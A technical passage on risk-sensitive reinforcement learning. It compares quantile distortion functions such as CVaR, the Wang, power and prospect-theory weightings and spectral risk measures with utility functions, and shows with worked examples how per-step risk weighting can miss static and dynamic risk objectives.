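The right-hand side is the average return at level h⁻¹(u), with u drawn uniformly. The sampling map β is therefore h⁻¹, the inverse of the distortion function. The agent never samples levels where h is flat, such as those above α for CVaR.

Dabney and colleagues write the integral against β, but it should be against the inverse of β. For CVaR at α = 0.1, β(u) = 0.1u has a slope of 0.1 everywhere, so under their formula every level would have a weight of 0.1 and the shortcut's value would be 0.1 × 8.5 = 0.85. Integrating against the inverse, min(τ/0.1, 1), gives the correct value of −5. The error doesn't affect their agent, which samples levels and never evaluates the integral. Ma and colleagues give the change of variables correctly.

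Taking the inverse also reverses the curvature. A cautious distortion function is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so the low levels get the large weights. Its inverse is convex and lies below the diagonal, so it maps each draw u to a lower level. Concavity therefore indicates caution in utility functions and distortion functions, but not in sampling maps.

Another convention measures levels from the top of the distribution. It weights level τ by h′(1 − τ), the slope at τ of the dual distortion 1 − h(1 − τ). The dual of a concave function is convex, so cautious functions are convex under this convention. It suits insurers, who work with losses and worry about the largest ones. Rawat's survey uses this convention for its general formula but pairs it with the CVaR function min(τ/α, 1), which belongs to the other convention. As written, the formula averages the best α share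 of returns and values the shortcut at 10. The survey's instruction to draw levels from [0, α] is still correct.

Ma and colleagues describe two ways to compute a distorted expectation from a trained network. The agent can move the levels by querying the network at h⁻¹(u), or keep them evenly spread and multiply each output by h′(τ). The second way is useful when h⁻¹ has no simple formula. If the outputs are fixed, as in QR-DQN, the i-th of N outputs gets weight h(i/N) − h((i − 1)/N), and the weights add up to 1.

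### Wang, power and prospect-theory weightings

CVaR ignores everything above level α. Three other weightings use the whole distribution.

The Wang weighting, which came from insurance pricing, is h(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + b), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Its sampling map, Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − b), converts the draw u into a number of standard deviations, subtracts b and converts the result back to a quantile level. If the return is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the value is exactly μ − bσ. At b = 0.75, the weight is 4.3 at level 0.01, 0.75 at the median and 0.13 at level 0.99, so good outcomes still affect the value slightly. The agent prefers the safe route once b reaches about 0.14.

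Papers differ on which sign of the parameter makes an agent cautious. Ma and colleagues define the weighting as a distortion function, so a positive parameter means caution. Dabney and colleagues use the same formula as a sampling map, so the parameter must be negative to have that effect.

The cautious form of the power weighting is h(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ with k above 1, and its sampling map is 1 − (1 − u)^(1/k). Dabney and colleagues write k as 1 + |η|, with η negative. When k is a whole number, the value equals the expected worst return of k independent trips. For k = 3, the probability of at least one crash in three trips on the shortcut is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, so the route's value is 10 − 30 × 0.143 = 5.7. The bold form, h(τ) = τᵏ, gives the expected best return of k trips.

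The prospect-theory weighting describes people. Tversky and Kahneman proposed it in 1992 to account for the way people give rare, extreme outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant:

w(τ) = τ^η / (τ^η + (1 − τ)^η)^(1/η).

Dabney and colleagues use η = 0.71, a value that Wu and Gonzalez fitted to human choices in 1996. As a distortion function, w is steep at both ends and gives the shortcut's crash a weight of 10.6 per cent, about twice its probability. As a sampling map, w has the opposite effect, because its steep ends spread few draws over many levels. The agent then samples the crash on only 1.6 per cent of draws.

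The table compares the shortcut with the "lucky route" from the previous section, which returns 7 on nineteen trips out of twenty and 37 on the other.

| Weighting | Distortion function | Sampling map | Shortcut | Lucky route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | τ | u | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | min(τ/0.1, 1) | 0.1u | −5.0 | 7.0 |
| Wang, b = 0.75 | Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + 0.75) | Φ(Φ⁻¹(u) − 0.75) | 4.4 | 7.2 |
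| Power, k = 3 | 1 − (1 − τ)³ | 1 − (1 − u)^(1/3) | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Prospect theory as a distortion function | w(τ) | inverse of w | 6.8 | 11.2 |
| Prospect theory as a sampling map | inverse of w | w(u) | 9.5 | 7.3 |

An agent that uses w as a distortion function gives extra weight to rare disasters and rare windfalls, so it would avoid the shortcut but choose the lucky route over a sure 11. An agent that uses w as a sampling map gives both less weight and takes the shortcut more readily than a risk-neutral agent would. Dabney and colleagues' agent used w as a sampling map, and their plot of the weighted distributions shows that this shrinks the tails. Experiments with that agent therefore don't test how an agent with human-like probability weighting would behave.

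### Spectral risk measures

CVaR leaves out good outcomes, which can be a defect. Suppose one route always returns 8, and another returns 8 on a tenth of trips and 100 on the rest. At α = 0.1, both have a CVaR of 8, so the agent has no reason to choose the second. Moghimi and Ku (2025) cite this problem as "Blindness to Success" in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*.

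Spectral risk measures, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, keep the agent cautious without requiring it to ignore the upper part of the distribution. They are distorted expectations whose weight φ(τ) = h′(τ) never increases with τ (equivalently, h is concave), so a worse outcome gets at least as much weight as a better one. CVaR, the Wang weighting with positive b and the cautious power weighting are all spectral risk measures. The prospect-theory weighting is not, because as a distortion function it gives the best outcomes extra weight.

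Every spectral risk measure is also a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, as Moghimi and Ku (2025) explain in *Beyond CVaR*. A CVaR at level α adds weight 1/α to every level below α and nothing above it. If the average gives the CVaR at level α a share μ(dα), the total weight on level τ is

φ(τ) = ∫ (1/α) μ(dα), taken over all α from τ to 1.

As τ rises, fewer CVaRs remain in the integral, so the weight never increases. For example, an equal mix of the mean (CVaR at α = 1) and the CVaR at α = 0.1 gives a weight of 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 below level 0.1 and 0.5 above it. Under this mix, the shortcut is worth (8.5 − 5)/2 = 1.75, and the route that usually returns 100 is worth about 49, compared with the sure 8.

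Two spectra can give the same value for one risk but very different weights to a rarer one. Moghimi and Ku list an exponential spectrum, with φ(τ) proportional to exp(−cτ), and a proportional hazard spectrum, which corresponds to h(τ) = τ^(1/c) with c above 1. The exponential spectrum weights quantile levels and is not the same as exponential utility. With c = 5 for the exponential spectrum and c = 2 for the proportional hazard spectrum, both give the shortcut a value of about 3.3. If the crash probability were 0.1 per cent, the exponential spectrum would weight it as 0.5 per cent and the proportional hazard spectrum as 3.2 per cent. The proportional hazard spectrum's weight grows without limit as τ approaches zero, so it depends heavily on the part of the distribution for which the agent has the least data.

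### From a list of actions to a continuous range

A robot that sets a motor torque has a continuous range of actions, so it can't compute a value for every action and compare them, as an agent with two routes can. Actor-critic methods handle this by training two networks. The critic estimates the return quantiles for a given state and action, and the actor chooses the action. The algorithm calculates how the critic's value would change if the action changed slightly, and adjusts the actor to raise that value. To make the actor cautious, the algorithm computes the value as a distorted expectation of the critic's quantiles instead of their mean.

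Suppose the driver can choose any speed s from 0 to 1. A trip normally returns 8 + 2s, and it ends in a crash at −20 with probability 0.05s². Speed 0 is the same as the safe route and speed 1 the same as the shortcut. The mean return is

8 + 2s − 0.05s²(28 + 2s),

which is highest at s = 2/3, where the crash probability is 2.2 per cent. CVaR at α = 0.1 makes the crash count ten times as much, so 0.5 replaces the factor 0.05. The best speed drops to 0.07, and the crash probability to about one in 4,000.

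Ma and colleagues built their agent, DSAC, on soft actor-critic, a method that also rewards the actor for varying its actions and so keeps it exploring. Leaving out a term for the future value of that variety, the actor minimises the average of

λ log π(a | x) − ρ(Z(x, a)),

where π(a | x) is the probability of the chosen action, λ sets the strength of the reward for variety and ρ is the risk measure. The variety bonus is itself random. Ma and colleagues therefore learn separate distributions for the task reward and the bonus and apply ρ only to the first, so that the actor doesn't treat its own exploration as a danger.

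Ma and colleagues point out that only an α share of the data can influence an estimate of CVaR, so a small α leaves most of the critic's information unused. A critic with fixed quantile levels also misses bad outcomes that are less likely than its lowest level, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, for 32 evenly spaced levels. In the speed example, a crash is less likely than that below s = 0.56, so all 32 outputs settle at the normal return, which rises with speed. An actor trained for CVaR at α = 0.1 would therefore speed up again and settle near 0.56 instead of 0.07. A critic that takes the level as an input can be queried below 0.016, but its estimates there are only as good as its data.

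Bruninx and colleagues used a 32-quantile critic to control the output of a simulated 370-megawatt Belgian offshore wind farm. The farm can save money by cutting its output when the electricity price is about to turn negative, but if it cuts too much, it pushes the price back above zero and pays a penalty. They trained a risk-neutral agent, then continued its training with CVaR at α = 0.05 or 0.01. The cautious agents caused 16 and 27 per cent fewer of these overshoots on average, with large differences between training runs. The worst-case costs barely changed, but they also include the cost of errors in the day-ahead wind forecast, which the controller can only partly offset. If the 32 levels were evenly spaced, the lowest output covered the worst 3.1 per cent of outcomes, which is too coarse to single out the worst 1 per cent.

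Changing α in DSAC requires training a new actor, because each actor learns actions for a single risk measure. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) avoids this by training one agent across a range of risk settings, so an operator can make it more or less cautious without retraining.

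## Are utility functions and quantile weights equivalent?

An agent can learn to avoid the shortcut through a concave utility function or through extra weight on the low quantiles. The two approaches are equivalent only for a narrow family of gambles. Outside it, they can rank the same options in opposite orders, so a designer can't simply pick whichever is easier to compute. Dabney and colleagues, in the paper that introduced implicit quantile networks, nevertheless call them "fundamentally equivalent" and add that Yaari (1987), in *The Dual Theory of Choice under Risk*, showed the two functions to be inverses of each other.

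### The inverse relation and where it stops

Yaari's function, f, acts on the probability that the return exceeds a given level, so it is the dual of the distortion function h: f(p) = 1 − h(1 − p). A cautious f is therefore convex, as *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes* (2016) also notes. For returns between 0 and 1, the value of a gamble in the dual theory is

∫₀¹ f(P(Z > t)) dt,

which is the ordinary mean when f(p) = p.

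A lottery that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has probability p of exceeding t for every t between 0 and 1, so its value under f is f(p). An agent with a utility function u, scaled so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, has expected utility p and certainty equivalent u⁻¹(p). The two rules agree on all such lotteries exactly when f is the inverse of u. For example, if u(z) = √z and f(p) = p², an even chance of winning 1 is worth 0.25 under both rules.

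The relation holds between u and f, but Dabney and colleagues' formula uses h, and for h the claim fails even on these lotteries. Using the inverse of the square root as h would give h(τ) = τ², which puts extra weight on good outcomes and values the even chance at 0.75.

The two methods can disagree when a lottery has three possible prizes. Suppose a lottery pays 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Under the square-root utility, its expected utility is (0 + 0.707 + 1)/3 = 0.569, so its certainty equivalent is 0.569², or 0.324. The chance that the prize exceeds t is 2/3 for t below 1/2 and 1/3 for t between 1/2 and 1, so weighting with f(p) = p² gives a value of ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 0.278.

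A lottery that pays 1 with probability 0.55 is worth 0.3025 under both rules. The agent with the utility function prefers the three-prize lottery to this one, and the agent with the quantile weights has the opposite preference. The rules can disagree even about the value of a two-prize lottery if the lower prize isn't 0. For example, an even chance of 1/2 or 1 is worth 0.729 under the utility function and 0.625 under the quantile weights. No other f would make the rules agree on every lottery, because matching them on lotteries that pay only 0 or 1 already fixes f at every probability.

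Expected utility and a distorted expectation rank all gambles alike only when both reduce to the plain average. Two rules that rank all gambles alike also tie each gamble with the same sure return, so their certainty equivalents match. Adding a constant c to every return raises a distorted expectation by c. *Additive consistency of risk measures and its application to risk-averse routing* (Cominetti and Torrico, 2013) proves that only linear and exponential utility functions have certainty equivalents that behave this way. Doubling every return also doubles a distorted expectation, but it does not always double the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, so only linear utility remains.

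### Two ways of mixing gambles

The theories differ in one axiom. Expected utility theory assumes independence, which means that if an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to the same mixture of Y and Z, for any third gamble Z and any mixing probability. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, gives the usual argument for this axiom. Suppose a coin gives the agent Z if it lands tails, and its choice of X or Y if it lands heads. The choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then the agent faces X against Y, as before, so it has no reason to choose differently.

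Yaari replaced this with independence for mixtures of payments. An equal probability mixture of the safe route and the shortcut returns 8 half the time, 10 on 47.5 per cent of trips and −20 on 2.5 per cent. An equal mixture of payments averages the two routes' quantile functions at each level, which gives −6 up to level 0.05 and 9 above it. If an agent prefers X to Y, dual independence requires it to keep that preference after averaging the quantile function of each with that of Z.

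Mixing quantile functions is the same as averaging the returns themselves if the returns all rise and fall together, a condition called comonotonicity. Without this condition, the axiom would rule out caution. Suppose X pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads, Y pays 1 if it lands tails, and each pays 0 otherwise. X and Y have the same distribution, so the agent is indifferent between them. The axiom would then require the agent to remain indifferent after each is averaged with Y, and so to value a sure 1/2 (½X + ½Y) the same as the gamble Y. Comonotonicity excludes this case because X and Y hedge each other.

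Expected utility is linear in probability mixtures and distorted expectation is linear in payment mixtures, so each rule obeys its own axiom. The converse, that an agent satisfying either axiom must use the matching formula, is harder to prove. *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories* (Dentcheva and Ruszczyński, 2012) proves it for both axioms with the same argument. The proof forms the set of differences between each preferred gamble and the gamble it beats. Independence makes this set convex, and the set does not contain zero, so a hyperplane separates it from zero. The hyperplane defines a linear scale on which every preferred gamble scores higher than the one it beats. If the gambles are represented as probability distributions, a continuous linear scale is an expected utility. If they are represented as quantile functions, it is a weighted average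 of quantiles, provided that the agent never prefers a gamble that is worse at every quantile level.

EconPort's *The Dual Theory*, an entry in an online economics handbook, lists the other four axioms: only the distribution matters, the ranking is complete and transitive, small changes in a distribution don't cause jumps in preference, and a distribution that is at least as good at every level ranks at least as high. Expected utility with a continuous, increasing utility function satisfies all four. So "dual" fairly describes how the theories are related, and Dabney and colleagues are accurate when they say in their next sentence that the designer is choosing which kind of mixing should leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

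### The Allais paradox

Independence is an attractive principle, but people often violate it. The standard example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 10%: $5 million; 89%: $1 million; 1%: nothing |
| Second choice | 11%: $1 million; 89%: nothing | 10%: $5 million; 90%: nothing |

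Most people choose A in the first row and B in the second, but an agent that maximises expected utility must choose A twice or B twice, whatever its utility function, unless it is indifferent. In the first row, both options contain an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. Removing it leaves 0.11u(1) for A and 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) for B, with prizes in millions of dollars. In the second row, both options contain an 89 per cent chance of nothing, and removing that leaves the same comparison.

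Quantile weighting allows the common pattern. With f(p) = p³, the cautious power weighting with k = 3, option B in the first row is worth 0.99³ × $1 million + 0.10³ × $4 million, or about $974,000, less than the sure million. In the second row, A is worth $1,331 and B $5,000. In both rows, choosing B adds one percentage point to the chance of getting nothing. That point has a weight of 3 per cent in the first row, where it lies at the bottom of the distribution, but only 0.03 per cent in the second, where it lies between levels 0.89 and 0.90.

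Machina recounts that Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, first made the common choices and then decided they were a mistake. But in three experiments published between 1968 and 1974, subjects read arguments for and against the expected utility position, and none found a predominant net swing towards it.

The dual theory has its own odd consequences, which EconPort describes as the exact reverse of those of expected utility. One is that the size of the stakes never affects an agent's choice, so an agent that refuses an even chance of losing $10,000 or gaining $15,000 must also refuse an even chance of losing $1 or gaining $1.50. Neither theory fully describes how people choose, and evidence about human choices doesn't settle which axiom an artificial agent should satisfy.

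### Changing both routes in the same way

The two-route example shows what each axiom means in practice. Doubling every return moves an exponential-utility agent with a = 0.015 from the shortcut to the safe route, but an agent with quantile weights never switches. Never switching is an advantage if only the unit of reward has changed. But if doubling means a crash does twice as much damage, the designer may well want the agent to become more careful.

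Suppose that, whichever route the agent picks, there is a 10 per cent chance of a flood with a return of −30. Without the flood, the CVaR at α = 0.1 was 8 for the safe route and −5 for the shortcut. With it, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of floods on both routes, so both have a CVaR of −30 and the agent is indifferent. This violates independence, under which the agent should still strictly prefer the safe route. Under any utility function, the flood multiplies the difference in expected utility between the routes by 0.9, so the preference does not change.

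A different mixture reverses the preference. Suppose that nine times in ten someone cancels the trip and pays the agent 50. The worst tenth of outcomes then consists of the trips that go ahead, so the CVaR is the mean of the trip. That mean is 8 for the safe route and 8.5 for the shortcut, so the agent plans to take the shortcut. People tend to depart from independence in the other direction. According to Machina, they become more averse to risk in the unlucky event when the lucky one would have been very good.

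Whether such a reversal is a fault may depend on when the agent has to choose. Cominetti and Torrico describe a driver who prefers one of two roads beyond a bridge that may be closed. With Allais-type preferences, the driver might favour the other road when comparing complete journeys in advance. Cominetti and Torrico suggest that this inconsistency might disappear if the driver can wait to see whether the bridge is open before choosing.

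Cominetti and Torrico also consider adding the same stretch of road, with its own independent risk, to the end of either of two routes. One route has a normally distributed travel time with mean 11 and variance 1, and the other has mean 10 and variance 5. They score each route by its mean travel time plus the standard deviation. The Wang weighting with b = 1 gives the same numbers with a minus sign, because it values a normal return at its mean minus one standard deviation. The slower, steadier route is worth −12 and the faster one −12.24, so the agent takes the steadier route. Adding a stretch with mean 10 and variance 2 to both changes the values to −22.73 and −22.65, and the agent switches to the faster route.

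| Change to both options | Ranking by expected utility | Ranking by quantile weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every return | Can change unless U is linear or exponential | Never changes |
| Multiply every return by a positive constant | Can change unless U is linear, or a power or logarithm of positive returns | Never changes |
| Mix in a third gamble by probability | Never changes | Can change unless h(τ) = τ |
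| Average the quantile functions with a third gamble's | Can change unless U is linear | Never changes |
| Add an independent gamble to every return | Can change unless U is linear or exponential | Can change unless h(τ) = τ |

The rules also differ over rare losses, and this difference matters more for safety. Suppose one road normally returns 10 but has a 0.1 per cent chance of −20, and another normally returns 10 but has a 0.2 per cent chance of −5. The second road's loss, measured from 10, is half as large and twice as likely. Both roads are worth 9.7 under CVaR at α = 0.1, and 9.91 under the power weighting with k = 3. Under exponential utility with a = 0.1, the first is worth 9.81 and the second 9.93.

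The reason is that a smooth distortion function is almost a straight line near zero, so doubling a tiny probability doubles its weight and cancels the effect of halving the loss. Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2021) show in *Probability Premium and Attitude Towards Probability* that someone who maximises the expected value of a concave utility will pool a rare loss with others even if the others' losses are slightly more likely, whereas someone with smooth quantile weights will do so only if the others' losses are no more likely. CVaR therefore won't suit a designer who wants a large crash to count for more than a crash half as bad that is twice as likely. The proportional hazard weighting does distinguish the two, because its slope grows without limit near zero. With h(τ) = √τ, the roads are worth 9.05 and 9.33.

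Even "risk-averse" has a less definite meaning under quantile weighting. It can mean that the agent prefers the mean of a gamble to the gamble itself, or that it dislikes any change that spreads the returns further apart while keeping the mean. Under expected utility, both hold exactly when U is concave. Under quantile weighting, the first requires only h(τ) ≥ τ at every level, while the second requires h to be concave. Suppose h rises steadily to 0.5 at level 0.2, stays flat until level 0.5 and then follows the diagonal. The agent never prefers a gamble to its mean, but it ignores returns between levels 0.2 and 0.5. It would therefore accept worse returns there in exchange for equally large gains higher up, even though this spreads the returns and leaves the mean unchanged.

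### CVaR as a utility function with a movable kink

Some links between the two families are exact. The most useful, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000, writes CVaR as the solution of a small optimisation problem:

CVaR_α(Z) = max over s of { s − E[(s − Z)₊]/α }.

Here (s − Z)₊ is the amount by which the return falls short of s, or zero if it doesn't. Cominetti and Torrico give the version for costs, which takes a minimum and has the opposite signs.

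This works because, as s increases, the first term grows at rate 1 and the second at rate P(Z < s)/α. The expression stops rising when the probability of a return below s reaches α, so the best s is the α-quantile. At this s, the expected shortfall is the integral of s − F⁻¹(τ) from 0 to α. Dividing it by α and subtracting the result from s gives (1/α) ∫₀^α F⁻¹(τ) dτ, which is the definition of CVaR.

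For the shortcut at α = 0.1, the expression equals 0.5s − 10 when s is between −20 and 10. It reaches its maximum of −5 at s = 10, then falls steeply. This maximum equals the average of the worst tenth.

For any fixed s, the expression is the expected value of an ordinary concave utility function,

U_s(z) = s − (s − z)₊/α,

which has slope 1/α below s and is flat above it. CVaR therefore looks like an expected utility, except that the kink moves to suit each distribution. It is at 10 for the shortcut and at 8 for the safe route, and holding it in one place can change the answer:

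| Position of the kink | Safe route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| s = 8 | 8 | −6 |
| s = 10 | −10 | −5 |
| Best s for each route | 8 | −5 |

An agent with the kink fixed at 10 takes the shortcut, because it treats the safe route's 8 as a certain shortfall of 2 and multiplies it by ten. An agent with the kink fixed at 8 makes the same choice as CVaR. In general, the option with the highest CVaR also maximises expected utility when the kink is at that option's own α-quantile. The order of maximising over options and kink positions doesn't matter, so an agent can find the best option for each kink position s and then pick the best s. CVaR planning methods use this. Every spectral risk measure is an average of CVaRs, so the same reasoning applies with a set of kinks.

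### Utility functions inferred from a choice

*Rationalizing Investors Choice* (Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel, 2018) gives a broader result of the same kind for an investor who can buy payoffs in every possible state of the market. It assumes only that the investor judges portfolios by their distribution of wealth and never prefers less to more. These assumptions cover quantile weighting and the 1992 version of prospect theory, but not the 1979 original, which can favour a gamble that is worse at every quantile. Any optimal portfolio for such an investor is also optimal for some investor who maximises the expected value of a concave utility function.

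Their argument is easiest to follow when all states are equally likely. Suppose a portfolio paid more in a state where claims were expensive than in one where they were cheap. Swapping the two payoffs would cost less and leave the distribution unchanged, so the portfolio can't have been optimal. An optimal portfolio therefore pays the most where claims are cheapest. Such a portfolio also maximizes expected utility for a utility function whose slope at each payoff is proportional to the price of a claim on the state with that payoff. This function is concave because higher payoffs go with lower prices.

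For example, suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and a claim to $1 costs 60 cents if it pays in the slump and 40 cents if it pays in the boom. An investor with $10 gives the worse half of outcomes a weight of 0.55 and the better half 0.45. A dollar spent on slump claims adds 0.55/0.60 = 0.92 to the portfolio's weighted value, and a dollar spent on boom claims adds 0.45/0.40 = 1.125, so the investor buys only boom claims and receives $25 in a boom and nothing in a slump. An investor who maximizes the expected value of the utility function U(x) = 1.2x − 0.008x² makes the same purchase, because the slopes of U at 0 and 25 are 1.2 and 0.8, the same ratio as the two prices.

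The fit depends on those prices. If they changed to 58 and 42 cents, the investor with quantile weights would still spend everything on the boom, but an investor with this utility function would move some money to the slump. The inferred utility function explains one choice in one market but doesn't reproduce the investor's ranking of gambles. Bernard and colleagues say they do not mean to replace the alternative theories, whose main purpose is to compare gambles. A reinforcement learning agent faces a different set of possible returns in every state, so a utility function inferred from one decision could give the wrong answer in the next.

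### Using both functions at once

An agent can also apply a utility function and a distortion function together, and the order makes no difference. If the distortion function raises the crash probability from 5 to 10 per cent and the utility function replaces each return z by U(z), the result is U(−20) with probability 0.10 and U(10) with probability 0.90 either way.

Chambers, Liu and Wang (2024), in *A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions*, prove that a rule for turning one distribution into another must be a probability distortion if it commutes with every increasing, continuous utility function, and a utility transform if it commutes with every distortion. Utility transforms don't generally commute with one another. For example, adding 1 and then doubling gives 2x + 2, while doubling first gives 2x + 1. The two families are dual in the sense that each determines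 the other, but individual utility functions are not converted into distortion functions or vice versa.

Applying both and taking the average gives rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982. For returns z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … ≤ z_n with cumulative probabilities p₁, …, p_n, and p₀ = 0, its value is

Σ U(z_i) [h(p_i) − h(p_{i−1})].

If h(τ) = τ, this is expected utility, and if U is linear, it is the dual theory. *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, a 1994 paper in *Theory and Decision*, argues for using both U and h because the value of an extra unit of return is separate from how an agent responds to probabilities. In expected utility, the shape of U has to represent both.

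Combining a mildly risk-averse utility function with a mildly risk-averse quantile weighting can change an agent's decision. For the shortcut, exponential utility with a = 0.01 gives a certainty equivalent of 8.27. Power weighting with k = 1.2 raises the crash's weight only from 5 to 6 per cent and gives 8.21. An agent that uses either method alone takes the shortcut, but one that uses both assigns it a value of 7.93 and takes the safe route.

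The combined rule has fewer guarantees than either theory alone. Doubling the returns can change its rankings, as with exponential utility. Mixing a third gamble into both options can also change them, as with CVaR. Cominetti and Torrico prove that, among rank-dependent rules, only linear and exponential utility with undistorted probabilities always keep the same ranking when an independent gamble follows both options.

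## Does weighting risk at every step produce the intended policy?

Choosing between the safe route and the shortcut is a single decision, but a reinforcement learning agent usually makes many decisions in a row. In each state, the implicit quantile agent of Dabney and colleagues takes the action whose remaining return has the best risk-weighted value, ignoring the rewards it has already received. This rule finds the best policy if the risk measure is the mean. With most other measures, including CVaR, the resulting policy can score badly on the measure the agent used to choose its actions.

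### Static and dynamic risk

A designer who asks for a high CVaR usually means the CVaR of the agent's whole return. This is static risk, which applies the risk measure ρ once, to the distribution of that return. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz consider static risk somewhat easier to interpret than the main alternative, dynamic risk.

Dynamic risk applies ρ again at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of the next state:

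D(x, b) = ρ( R + γ max D(X′, b′) )

The maximum runs over the next actions b′. (Actions are written as b because a stands for the strength of risk aversion in exponential utility.) Each D is a single number, so this calculation discards the rest of the distribution at every step. Many papers call it "nested" risk. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use "nested" and "dynamic" interchangeably, although formally a dynamic risk measure need not be nested.

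Static and dynamic risk can differ even when the agent has no decisions to make. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) describes a process with two random steps and four equally likely endings, the worst two of which cost 4 and 2. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the endings, giving a cost of 3. Dynamic CVaR keeps only the worse half of the possibilities at each step, giving 4, the cost of a single ending with a probability of one in four.

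This compounding gets worse with more steps. At α = 0.1, three steps are enough for an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand to determine the value. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan (2021) construct a problem in which an agent with dynamic CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote chance of losing 5.

The per-step rule passes the full return distribution back from state to state, as in the distributional Bellman equation, and uses ρ only to pick the action in each state.

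For the mean, all three approaches lead to the same policy. An average of averages, weighted by their probabilities, is the overall average, so nesting changes nothing. Past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them. Raising the mean return from one state can only raise the overall mean, so the agent can improve each state separately. With CVaR, the agent can still ignore a constant added to every option. But a CVaR of CVaRs isn't the overall CVaR, and improving the CVaR in one state can make the overall CVaR worse.

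### Two gambles in a row

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-state example with two decisions and no discounting. At each decision, the agent can accept a certain reward of −5 or take a gamble that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. The objective is the CVaR of the total reward at α = 0.1.

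The per-step calculation starts from the second decision. The gamble loses 10 in the worst tenth of outcomes, so its CVaR is −10 and the agent prefers the sure −5. Gambling at the first decision would then lead to a total of 95 or −15, with a CVaR of −15, while accepting the sure loss leads to −10, so the agent accepts −5 both times.

If it gambled twice, its total would be 200 with probability 0.81, 90 with probability 0.18 and −20 with probability 0.01. The worst tenth consists of the 1 per cent of runs that end at −20 and another 9 per cent that end at 90, so the CVaR is

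(0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90) / 0.1 = 79.

(Zhou and colleagues print 7.9, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

| Policy | Possible totals | Mean | CVaR at 0.1 | Worst total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept −5 twice (per-step rule) | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Gamble at one fixed decision | 95, −15 | 84 | −15 | −15 |
| Gamble twice | 200, 90, −20 | 178 | 79 | −20 |

The per-step policy does much worse on the stated objective, but its lowest possible total return is higher, so a designer who cared only about that minimum would prefer it.

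The rule goes wrong because it uses the same α at both decisions. If the agent gambles at the first decision, it loses in a tenth of runs, and those runs make up the worst tenth of totals. To raise their average, the agent should maximise its mean return after the loss, which means gambling again. The per-step rule instead optimises for the worst tenth of outcomes after the loss, which is only 1 per cent of all runs.

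The shortfall has no upper limit. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 100, gambling twice would have a CVaR of 889, but the per-step agent would still accept −5 twice. Zhou and colleagues prove that for quantile weightings other than the mean, repeated per-step updates are not guaranteed to converge to the best value for the whole return.

### Plans that the agent would not carry out

Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, so a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best after some outcomes are known. Gagne and Dayan illustrate this with a path that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second decision. There the agent can take a sure 0 or a gamble that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

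At the start, with α = 0.1, the plan to gamble has a CVaR of (0.01 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1) / 0.1 = 0.7 and the plan to take the sure 0 has a CVaR of 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But if it reaches the second decision and applies the same α to the remaining return, the gamble has a CVaR of −2, so the agent takes the sure 0 instead.

An agent trained with the per-step rule stores, for the second decision, the return distribution of the action it will actually take. It therefore values the path at 0 from the start, so it avoids the broken plan but doesn't achieve the CVaR of 0.7.

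One remedy is to keep to the original plan by adjusting α along the way. Every run that reaches the second decision is in the worst tenth, so the agent should change α from 0.1 to 1 there and choose by the mean. Another remedy is to make dynamic risk the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a proof that, under a few basic conditions, every time-consistent dynamic risk measure has the nested form. The agent can then plan backwards and keep to its plan, but the new objective may be far more cautious than the designer intended.

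### Missing both objectives

In general, the per-step rule finds neither the dynamic nor the static optimum, although it and dynamic CVaR both favour accepting −5 twice in the example with two gambles. Lim and Malik (2022) prove the general result in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* using two small problems, given here with α = 0.1 and numbers that meet their conditions.

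In one problem, the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and a two-stage lottery that pays 0 if both stages fail and 1 otherwise. Each stage fails with probability 0.2, so the lottery pays 0 only 4 per cent of the time, and its CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. The agent makes only this one decision, so the per-step rule agrees with static CVaR and selects the lottery. Dynamic CVaR gives the lottery a value of 0, because each stage fails more than a tenth of the time, and so ranks the sure 0.01 higher.

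The other problem puts the decision between the stages. The first stage gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure 0.01 and another 0.8 chance of 1. Taking the chance is better for the whole return, again with a CVaR of 0.6. But once the agent reaches the decision, the chance fails more than a tenth of the time, so the per-step agent values it at 0 and takes the 0.01. The CVaR of its whole return is then 0.01. The per-step rule misses the best policy even though that policy doesn't depend on past rewards and takes the same action whenever the agent reaches that state.

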